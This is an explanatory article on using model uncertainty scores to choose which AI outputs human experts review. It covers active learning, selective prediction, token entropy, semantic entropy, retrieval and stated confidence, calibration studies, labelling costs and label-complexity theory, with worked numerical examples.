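# Using model uncertainty to choose which outputs experts review

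## What uncertainty-triggered review is

Uncertainty-triggered review is a way to choose which of an AI system's outputs human experts check. Software scores how uncertain the model was about each output and sends the most uncertain ones to the experts. Some selection is needed because a generative model (one that produces text, code or images) can produce thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs to check a handful. The usual alternative is random sampling, which gives every output the same chance of selection. If experts check 200 of 10,000 answers at random, each answer has a 2% chance of being checked, however uncertain the model was about it.

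This practice is also loosely called "case mining", but most of the research appears under "active learning" and "selective prediction". Active learning is a training loop that uses the current model to choose which examples people label next. In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise hands the case over, often to a human expert. Both use uncertainty to pick out cases, but active learning is meant to improve the model over time, while selective prediction is meant to reduce the mistakes the system makes now.

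### The loop

The practice runs in five steps:

1. A model produces outputs, for instance answers to customers' questions.
2. Software attaches an uncertainty score to each output.
3. A selection rule turns the scores into a review queue. The rule may take everything above a threshold, or simply the 200 highest scores if the budget covers 200. (The technical literature says "acquisition function" for the formula that does the ranking.)
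4. Experts label the queue. A label can be a verdict, a grade or a rewritten answer.
5. The labels go to use, and the loop starts again. If they retrain the model that supplies the scores, the next queue will look different.

Most of the trouble starts in the last step, because "use" covers three different things.

### Three uses for a label

An expert's label can correct the output the expert has just read, so that nobody acts on a wrong answer. It can also be used to train a model or to help measure how often the system is wrong. A queue that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

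Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them (5%) wrong, and experts have time to review 200. If they review the 200 most uncertain answers, they might find 60 wrong ones, compared with about 10 in a random sample. They could then correct six times as many errors, but the error rate among the answers they reviewed would be 30%, six times the true rate. The error rate in a random sample equals the true rate on average, and is usually within about three percentage points of it. Lewis and Gale (1994), who named uncertainty sampling, warned in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from a non-random sample would need new methods.

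In the same example, 440 wrong answers fall outside the queue. Some narrowly missed the cutoff, and a larger review budget would include them. Others are confident errors: wrong outputs with low uncertainty scores, which the ranking puts last.

If a system gives fifty customers nearly the same wrong answer, all fifty need correcting, but a model trained on the corrections will get most of the benefit from the first few. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that a batch of the top-scoring items often works badly because the items overlap in what they can teach, and that random batches generally do better. This is a problem for uncertainty-triggered review, where the obvious way to fill a queue is to take the top of the list. Researchers have designed batch rules that also reward variety, and these mostly beat random batches.

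### Three classic scores

The standard uncertainty scores come from classification, where a model spreads its probability over a fixed list of labels. Write p₁ for the probability of the most likely label, p₂ for the runner-up, and so on. Settles gives three formulas:

- Least confidence = 1 − p₁. High values mean high uncertainty.
- Margin = p₁ − p₂. Here *low* values mean high uncertainty, because the top two labels are nearly tied.
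- Entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over all the labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and highest when every label is equally likely.

Take a classifier that sorts answers into "correct", "incomplete" and "wrong", and that gives one answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Least confidence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46 = 1.49 bits, close to the three-label maximum of 1.58. A second answer shows how the scores come apart:

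| Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

Least confidence ranks the two answers equally. Margin ranks the second answer higher for review because its top two labels have nearly equal probabilities, while entropy ranks the first higher because its probability is spread more widely. With only two labels, all three scores pick the item whose probability is nearest 0.5. Settles reports that experiments comparing the three have given mixed results, and suggests margin or least confidence for reducing classification errors and entropy for getting accurate probabilities.

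If the probabilities are right, the least-confidence score, 1 − p₁, is also the chance that the top label is wrong. Selective prediction relies on this. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes a rule that Chow published in 1957. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and a smaller loss, c, to a handover. The average loss from answering is 1 − p₁, so the system should hand the case over whenever 1 − p₁ is greater than c. If c is 0.2, the expert reviews every answer with less than 80% confidence.

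A model writing a paragraph doesn't spread probability over a short list of labels, as a classifier does, so its uncertainty has to be measured another way. Options include the entropy of each word piece and the agreement between repeated answers to the same question, but researchers haven't settled on one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that even for classification-style prompts, researchers do not agree on how to turn the probability of a whole sequence into a score for abstaining.

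### What a high score can mean

Two items can have the same score for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more information, in this case a dictionary. Uncertainty about the coin toss is aleatoric because it belongs to the item itself, and no further information will settle it.

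In expert review, the coin toss corresponds to an answer on which competent experts disagree. Such an answer may well get a high uncertainty score and enter the review queue, but one more label will do little to lower the score. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the equation of "epistemic" with "reducible" and describes ignorance that no amount of further data from the same source can remove.

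Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often its outputs are right. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of them should be correct. Neural networks used to come close to this on simple tasks, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer and more accurate networks no longer did. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found a similar problem in large language models (LLMs). The models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, with the widest gap on hard tests, but they were underconfident on easy tests. This is a problem for a review threshold, which relies on high uncertainty scores to flag hard questions for expert review.

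Newer models don't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model, came last with 0.367, compared with 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

How much miscalibration matters depends on the selection rule. If every confidence is 20 points too high, a threshold at 80% lets far too many answers through, but the 200 least confident answers stay the same. A queue with a fixed budget needs only a good ranking. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking on very hard material. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, gave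 each a probability of success, and then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a conjecture the model resolved had a higher probability than one it did not about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A ranking of that quality would improve a review queue but leave many errors near the bottom of the queue. Recalibration won't help much with those errors because, as Rabanser shows, an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order cannot repair a bad order.

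A threshold can work even if the model's raw confidence is unreliable, as long as there is labelled data to set it with. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses labelled answers to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the error rate at each possible threshold, then chooses the most permissive threshold whose estimate meets a target. The labelled answers must resemble those the threshold will later be applied to. Answers taken from an uncertainty-ranked queue do not, so this method still needs some random sampling.

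### From newswire headlines to language models

Lewis and Gale were trying to solve a problem with rare categories. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category and people can label 500, a random sample will usually contain no examples of it for a classifier to learn from. They proposed the original form of the loop: train a classifier on a few examples, apply it to all the unlabelled texts, have a person label the ones closest to a probability of 0.5, retrain, and repeat. They compared this to the older strategy of training on misclassified examples. Nobody can tell which texts are misclassified without labels, so the loop uses the classifier's own uncertainty to guess.

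The experiment used AP newswire headlines, 319,463 for training and 51,991 for testing, and ten categories that each covered less than 0.5% of the headlines. Each run started with three examples of the category and added four labels in each of 249 rounds, for 999 labels in all. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 labels chosen by uncertainty worked as well as 100,000 or more chosen at random, and in some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels.

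That 500-fold figure needs some care. For six of the ten categories, the 999 chosen headlines produced a better classifier than the entire training set. Lewis and Gale took this as a sign that their training method made poor use of large samples, which makes the saving look larger. On one category, "tickertalk", no method worked. The gain also depends on how rare the categories are. On an evenly split task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, Settles shows a real but much more ordinary gain, with 81% accuracy after 30 labels using uncertainty sampling and 73% using random sampling. A system that gets 5% of its answers wrong falls somewhere between these cases, since a random sample of 500 would already contain about 25 errors. Finally, Lewis and Gale's program looked up existing labels instead of using annotators, so their experiment measured the saving in labels but not in anyone's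 time.

Researchers have since used language models at nearly every step of this process. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which an LLM chooses the examples, writes new ones, or replaces the human annotator. In one of these methods, an LLM answers the same question several times, and the variation among its answers is the uncertainty score.

### Whose uncertainty the score measures

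With several models in play, "the model was uncertain" is ambiguous. It can refer to at least three of them.

The generator is the model that wrote the output. Its uncertainty shows up in the probabilities of the words it produced, or in how much its answers vary across repeated attempts. An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs in place of a human, and its uncertainty is about the grade. The two uncertainties can differ, for example when a generator splits its probability between several phrasings of a correct answer that any judge would easily pass. Both models may also be confident in an error, as when a generator produces a made-up citation with high probability and a judge that cannot look it up passes it with high confidence.

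The model can also be a small classifier that is still being trained, as it was for Lewis and Gale and still is in many studies. This also remains the normal case in practice. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 active-learning projects with human annotators, all from 2020 or later. Uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule. Most projects used small language models such as BERT, which people typically train to sort or tag text, and only two used a model with a billion parameters or more.

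Much of the evidence comes from settings where one small model supplies the uncertainty scores, is trained on the labels and is then evaluated. Review of a generative model's outputs often works differently. The scores may come from a large model that nobody retrains, while the labels are used to train a different, smaller model. The examples that are hard for the large model may not be the ones that would most improve the small one, so a result about BERT provides some evidence about such a system, but less than it appears to.

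### Gain per label and gain per hour

Nearly all of this research measures the cost of review by the number of labels, but organisations pay experts for their time. The two measures agree only if every item takes equally long to label. That is doubtful, because an item that is ambiguous for a model may also be ambiguous for a person, and so need more reading, more checking or a second opinion.

Suppose a model reaches a given accuracy with 150 labels under random sampling and 100 under uncertainty sampling, a third fewer. If a randomly chosen item takes three minutes to label and an uncertain one takes six, uncertainty sampling still takes longer overall, at 100 × 6 = 600 minutes compared with 150 × 3 = 450 for random sampling. Uncertainty sampling saves time only when the ratio of labels (here 150/100 = 1.5) is larger than the ratio of minutes per label (here 6/3 = 2).

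The break-even point moves further once we count the fixed hours spent building the scoring software and setting up the annotation tool, plus any time experts spend waiting for a model to retrain before the next batch. Settles made the general point in 2010, citing measurements of real annotators, that labelling times can vary greatly between items and that active learning that ignores them may do no better than random selection.

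## How uncertainty signals are computed from a model's outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers score uncertainty about a whole answer in four main ways: they combine the token probabilities, compare repeated answers to the same question, check the documents the system retrieved, or ask the model how confident it is. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, and factors other than the model's lack of knowledge affect each score.

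### Token entropy

Token entropy is the entropy formula from classification, applied at one position in the text:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy at a position is a sum over every token the model could write next, which is 131,072 tokens for Mistral Small 3.1. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). If a model puts 98% probability on one token and 2% on another, the entropy at that position is about 0.1 nats. Four or five equally likely tokens give about 1.5 nats.

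A review queue ranks whole answers, so the software has to combine each answer's token scores into one, and the method it uses can change the ranking. If a 50-token answer has 49 tokens with an entropy of 0.1 and one with 1.5, its mean is (49 × 0.1 + 1.5) / 50 = 0.128. A second answer with 0.13 at every token has a higher mean, so it ranks first, even though no token in it stands out. Ranking by the maximum reverses the order, because the first answer scores 1.5 and the second 0.13. The maximum is the better score to rank by if the uncertain token is the year in a date or the amount in a contract.

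*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example using a related signal, the spread of the model's internal states. In a sentence that places Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, in Portugal, the signal jumps at the word "Portugal". Averaging the signal over the sentence, or taking only its value at the last token, hides the jump.

Many spikes in uncertainty have nothing to do with facts. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The highest values tended to fall on words such as "however", "thus", "wait" and "suppose", and the lowest on word endings and pieces of formulas. A model can have the facts right and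 still split its probability between "however" and "but". Spikes also cluster near paragraph breaks. In incorrect solutions to competition problems, *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that paragraph breaks made up only 2–3% of positions, but 18–35% of the most uncertain positions lay within two tokens of one.

The maximum has a weakness too, because any of the many connecting words and paragraph openings in a long answer can produce the spike. One compromise is to average over short windows of tokens and take the highest average. In the 50-token example, a five-token window around the spike averages 0.38, compared with 0.1 elsewhere. *ARES* (2025) found that windows of four to eight tokens were better than single tokens at picking out the points that mattered to a chain of reasoning, while windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal. Another compromise is to give more weight to tokens that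 carry meaning. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes TokenSAR, which leaves out each token in turn and weights it by how much the meaning of the answer changes.

A simpler family of scores looks only at the tokens the model actually wrote and multiplies their probabilities together. As *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, this costs almost nothing during generation, but longer outputs score lower by construction. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token answer gets 0.90 and a 100-token answer gets 0.37. The usual repair is to take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens:

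(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

This gives 0.99 for both answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this correction reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it, and that a score that only tracks length can look like a good error detector whenever long answers are wrong more often. This matters for a review budget because experts take longer to read a queue full of long answers.

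Averages of token probabilities do especially badly on long reasoning. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 39 percentage points for length-normalised probability and 42 for the plain average of token probabilities. Their alternative runs a second model over the same text, counts the tokens where the two models' predictions strongly disagree, and converts the count into a confidence score. Its error was 13 points. These results concern calibration, so they matter more when experts review every output below a confidence threshold than when they review a fixed number of outputs.

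### The entropy production rate

Few commercial interfaces return probabilities for the whole vocabulary. At best they return the K most likely tokens at each position. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, designed a score for this situation. The entropy production rate (EPR) is the average entropy per token, in bits, with each sum running over only the top K tokens:

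EPR = (1/T) Σₜ H_K(t)

Leaving out all but the ten most likely tokens does little harm. For Mistral Small, those ten typically held 99.99% of the probability.

EPR is a plain average, so it can hide a spike in entropy. The weighted version, WEPR, splits each token's entropy into the parts contributed by the most likely candidate, the second most likely, and so on. To capture spikes, it takes the largest value of each part across the answer as well as the average. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each of these values. The regression needs answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and Moslonka and colleagues consider hundreds to thousands of them realistic.

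Another experiment tested whether the score could detect answers that a model made up because it lacked the relevant pages. It used 50 questions written about one 81-page financial report, each with its answer and source page. Four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters answered every question with the relevant pages and again without them. EPR reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91 depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). WEPR reached 0.82 to 0.94, although its weights were learned only from trivia questions. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares ten repeated answers, reached 0.64 to 0.80.

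Those are strong results for a score that takes about 80 microseconds to compute, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT, but the test was narrow. It used a single report and removed the right page altogether, which is a cruder failure than fetching last year's page by mistake, because last year's page gives the model a plausible figure to copy. On WebQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, WEPR reached only 0.65 to 0.73. Moslonka and colleagues also report false alarms where the model was uncertain about style or sentence structure, mostly near the start of an answer.

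Access to token probabilities may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. In one set of tests, detection stopped improving at around eight to ten candidates per token. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 candidates, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. It also reports that Google withdrew token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

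A model may return fewer candidate tokens than requested. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested five candidates from GPT-5.4 but received only one, perhaps because of the configuration. Their entropy score was therefore zero at every token, since entropy measures how probability is spread across candidates. On a set of finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC of their token-based score from 0.62 to 0.72.

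Teams that run an open-weight model can read every probability. Teams that use a closed model can feed its text to open models and score it there, as Li and colleagues did with a version of their disagreement count. This score measures the open models' uncertainty about the text, which may differ from that of the model that wrote it.

### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

If the probabilities are hidden, software can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer:

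self-consistency = (samples giving the most common answer) / (all samples)

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed getting better answers from a model by sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a majority vote. The size of the majority also turned out to be useful as a confidence score.

Say a customer-service model answers the same question about the return period ten times. Six answers are "two weeks", three are "14 days" and one is "30 days". If the software compares the exact words, self-consistency is 0.6, and the entropy over the three answers is

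−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

But "two weeks" and "14 days" are the same period. Once the software merges them, the answers split nine to one, self-consistency rises to 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent uncertainty therefore came from differences in wording.

Entropy over merged groups is called semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made it widely known in 2024 with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model or a smaller specialised model checks this. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average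 AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording. The models were small and are now old, but the reason for the gain still holds. The standard version weights the groups by token probabilities. A simpler version counts samples, as in the example above, so it needs only text, and it performed about as well.

The method's weak point is how it merges answers into groups. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into separate groups and a correct answer looked uncertain.

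Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested standard entailment models on pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence giving the same fact. The average score was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means equivalent. General-purpose text embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that software can measure similarity, have the opposite problem. Pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact had an average similarity of 0.91 because their other words were the same.

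Hoche and colleagues replaced pairwise comparison of answers with a new model trained on the original model's own sampled answers. In training, they treated two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect one as different. Using the new model in existing methods improved the results in 120 of 126 settings, and its best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. It also needs less computation because it processes each answer once, while comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 190 for twenty.

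Other successors avoid strict groups. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) surveys several, including kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity, and semantic entropy probes. The probes are small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal states during a single answer. They avoid the extra computation of sampling but require access to those states.

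Degrees of similarity can matter because strict grouping produces many ties. With ten samples, the smallest semantic entropy above zero is 0.33, from a nine-to-one split. Every question with unanimous samples scores exactly zero, so a selection rule cannot rank these questions against each other. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, between 39% and 99% of the questions with wrong answers scored zero, depending on the dataset. The 99% came from synthetic financial summaries with similar names and figures, and the grouping may be partly responsible, since it relied on embeddings. On GPT-5.4's answers, a graded score from the same embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.75 on these summaries, while the grouped score did no better than chance. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, the graded score also failed.

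Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. For example, Pawar and colleagues asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A well-informed model might give all of them over ten samples and get a high uncertainty score. An expert could usefully point out the ambiguity, but would have no missing fact to supply.

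A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such errors. Reasoning seems to make agreement less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) ran the same model with and without reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and got 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without. When there are fewer distinct answers, two wrong answers are more likely to match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve settings it tested, but none of the correlations was above 0.6.

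Uncertainty signals also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, and no single value works everywhere. Pawar and colleagues combined token and meaning signals in one classifier. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions but raised it from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that require several facts.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Ten samples for each of 10,000 outputs means 90,000 extra answers, or 450 for every item in a review queue of 200. With reasoning models, each extra answer includes a full chain of reasoning. Long texts take even more computation. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used software to split each one into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers per question. Their 21 biographies contained 150 claims, about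 seven each, so even one question per claim means about 20 extra answers per biography.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives its most common answer. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reduces the sampling needed by pooling one agree-or-disagree observation from each of many questions, rather than estimating each question's agreement precisely. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) cites a method that gives confident answers more weight in the vote and matches the accuracy of ordinary voting with over 40% fewer samples on average.

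### Retrieval confidence

Many systems look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. This adds uncertainty about whether the documents support the answer, which the other signals measure only indirectly. "Retrieval confidence" can refer to any of three measurements.

**Similarity** is how closely a fetched passage matches the question. The search software computes it, for instance from shared words or from the distance between embeddings, so it requires no further model calls. It mostly measures whether the topics match, so a question about a company's 2023 revenue will closely match a page about its 2022 revenue, which doesn't contain the answer. A word-overlap score may also be low for a page that answers the question in different words, such as one that uses only "myocardial infarction" when the question asks about heart attacks.

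**Sufficiency** is whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Another language model usually reads the passages to judge this, which adds one more call. The missing-page test of EPR assessed the same property indirectly, through the entropy of the answer. Sufficiency doesn't measure whether the passages are true or up to date. A system can also answer correctly with insufficient passages because the model learned the fact in training.

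**Change** is the difference between the model's answers with and without the documents. Computing it requires generating both answers and comparing them. A large change might mean that the documents supplied missing information, or that irrelevant text led the model away from a correct answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart using the correct answer, which isn't available in a live system.

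In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) measured change in this way while testing the closely related idea of using a model's uncertainty to decide whether to fetch documents. In July 2026 they ran 3,000 questions from six datasets through three commercial models, which the service they used listed as gpt-5.5, gemini-3.5-flash and claude-sonnet-5. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold fixed in advance for that model, the system fetched up to five passages and the model answered again. They measured quality with F1, which scores the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer.

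| Policy | Average F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve the same number at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

For each combination of dataset and model, the random baseline retrieves for exactly as many questions as the confidence rule does, but chooses them without regard to confidence. Any advantage over the baseline should therefore come from choosing better questions. The confidence rule beat it in 17 of 18 combinations, by 0.024 on average. A study of expert review needs the same comparison, with expert labels in place of retrievals.

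Not all of the 0.024 can come from better choices about when to retrieve. In one of the 17 wins, the OpenAI model on the 2Wiki dataset, confidence was below the threshold for every question, so the random control retrieved for the same questions, yet the confidence rule still scored 0.015 higher. Sah and colleagues built the control from stored outputs of the two fixed policies, so it skipped the provisional answer and its prompt, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore does not fully isolate the effect of confidence. In a separate check, low confidence was a modest predictor of which questions would benefit from documents, with an AUROC of 0.63.

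The rule also fetched 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28% more tokens, because the model first had to write a provisional answer to every question. It decides only when to retrieve, and many of the questions it flags need a document rather than an expert. A system that can both retrieve documents and call an expert would do better to retrieve first, then compute the score for its review queue on the answers that are still uncertain.

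### Stated confidence

The signal in that study was the model's own stated confidence. With this method, a prompt asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "almost certain", either with the answer or in a follow-up call. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) say the method is popular because most deployed models don't expose token probabilities. None of the three models Sah and colleagues used offered usable token probabilities.

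A model's stated confidence contains some information that its token probabilities do not. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal states they could read and change. They copied the internal state from just after an answer with low stated confidence to the same point after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. These internal states also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Stated confidence was only fair at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71.

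The scale of stated confidence is less trustworthy. In the retrieval study, average stated confidence was 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66 for the three models, but only 36%, 38% and 23% of their final answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching marks some correct answers wrong, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 to 50 points. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the prompt. Hsiao asked ten models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Adding a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past reduced calibration error for all ten, from 11.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4.1 but only from 13.1% to 11.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

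A confidence threshold can't be copied from one model to another. Sah and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0 for two of their models, so anything short of full confidence triggered retrieval. That happened on 98.5% of questions for the OpenAI model and 62.8% for Gemini. Gemini's confidence was 1.0 on the other 37% or so, and those questions would all tie for last in a review queue ranked by confidence. A low confidence score also doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or the outcome is random, like the roll of a die.

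Stated confidence is still useful for the little compute it takes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares it with self-consistency for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. In mathematics, stated confidence from one answer had an AUROC of 0.71, and self-consistency needed eight answers to reach 0.79. Averaging the two signals over two answers gave 0.84. The gains were smaller in other sciences and the humanities, but the two-answer combination still beat either signal alone with eight answers. This may be partly because self-consistency can only be 0.5 or 1 with two samples, so adding stated confidence breaks ties.

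### Access, cost and main confusion

| Family | Access needed | Extra cost per output | What it can mistake for ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the top tokens, ideally eight to ten per position | No extra calls; about 80 microseconds for EPR | A free choice of wording |
| Self-consistency and semantic entropy | Text only, for the versions that count samples | Nine more full answers for ten samples, plus the comparisons | An ambiguous question, or equivalent answers left unmerged |
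| Retrieval confidence | Search scores, fetched passages, or the ability to run the model without them | Nothing for similarity; one call for sufficiency; one more answer and a comparison for change | A mismatch in vocabulary, or missing documents for a fact the model knows |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or one more call | The model's habits with numbers, and the wording of the prompt |

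## Which uncertainty an expert label can reduce

An expert's label may not improve the model much even when the uncertainty score is high, since experts may be evenly split on the item. Researchers have worked out how much a well-chosen label can improve a model under ideal conditions, and how quickly the advantage shrinks when those conditions fail.

### A cutoff on a line

Choosing which answers experts label helps most when the problem has only one dimension. Suppose software gives every answer a risk score, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and experts reject every answer that scores above some unknown cutoff. The task is to find the cutoff to within 0.01.

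Finding the cutoff to within about 0.01 takes roughly 100 labels with random sampling, because 100 random points on the line lie about 0.01 apart. A binary search takes about 7. The expert first labels the answer at 0.5. If the expert accepts it, the cutoff must be higher, so the expert labels the answer at 0.75 next. Each label halves the remaining interval, so after seven labels it is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. Uncertainty sampling chooses the same answers in this example, because the answer in the middle of the interval is the one whose label is hardest to predict.

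For a target error of ε, random sampling needs about 1/ε labels and binary search needs about log₂(1/ε), so binary search saves more labels as the required accuracy rises. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* compares a million random labels with about 20 chosen ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses this problem as its standard illustration of an exponential speedup.

This example assumes that experts never disagree, that a single cutoff separates good answers from bad ones, and that the model updates after every label. Expert review rarely meets these conditions.

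### Noisy labels

Suppose experts disagree often enough that even the best possible rule contradicts 10% of their labels. Write ν for this unavoidable error rate and ε for how close to it we want to get. When ν is large compared with ε, the results that Dasgupta surveys come down to the following, leaving out constants and smaller terms:

- Random sampling: ν/ε² labels
- Active learning: ν²/ε² labels

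With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these are 1,000 and 100, so active learning needs a tenth as many labels. With ν = 0.3 and the same ε, they are 3,000 and 900, so it needs three tenths as many. The saving no longer grows with the accuracy required, and it shrinks as experts disagree more.

Older versions of this guarantee included a multiplier that could cancel the saving for some types of classifier. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes the multiplier from the main term, proving that the best active algorithm beats random sampling for every type of classifier, by a factor proportional to ν. The proof uses a new algorithm, so it doesn't show that sending experts the most uncertain items would work as well.

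*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) studies uncertainty sampling with logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two labels with a straight boundary. It measures data efficiency, which is the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error rate divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs.

Their argument compares how much one label says about the position of the boundary. If an item has probability p of getting the first label, that amount is proportional to p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 on the boundary, where p is 0.5, and uncertainty sampling takes its items from there. Random items are mostly far from the boundary and contribute less. For a calibrated classifier with a final error rate of Err, their average lies between Err/2 and Err. Dividing 0.25 by each of these gives

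1/(4 × Err) < data efficiency < 1/(2 × Err)

At a final error of 5%, chosen labels are worth 5 to 10 random ones. At 20%, they are worth 1.25 to 2.5.

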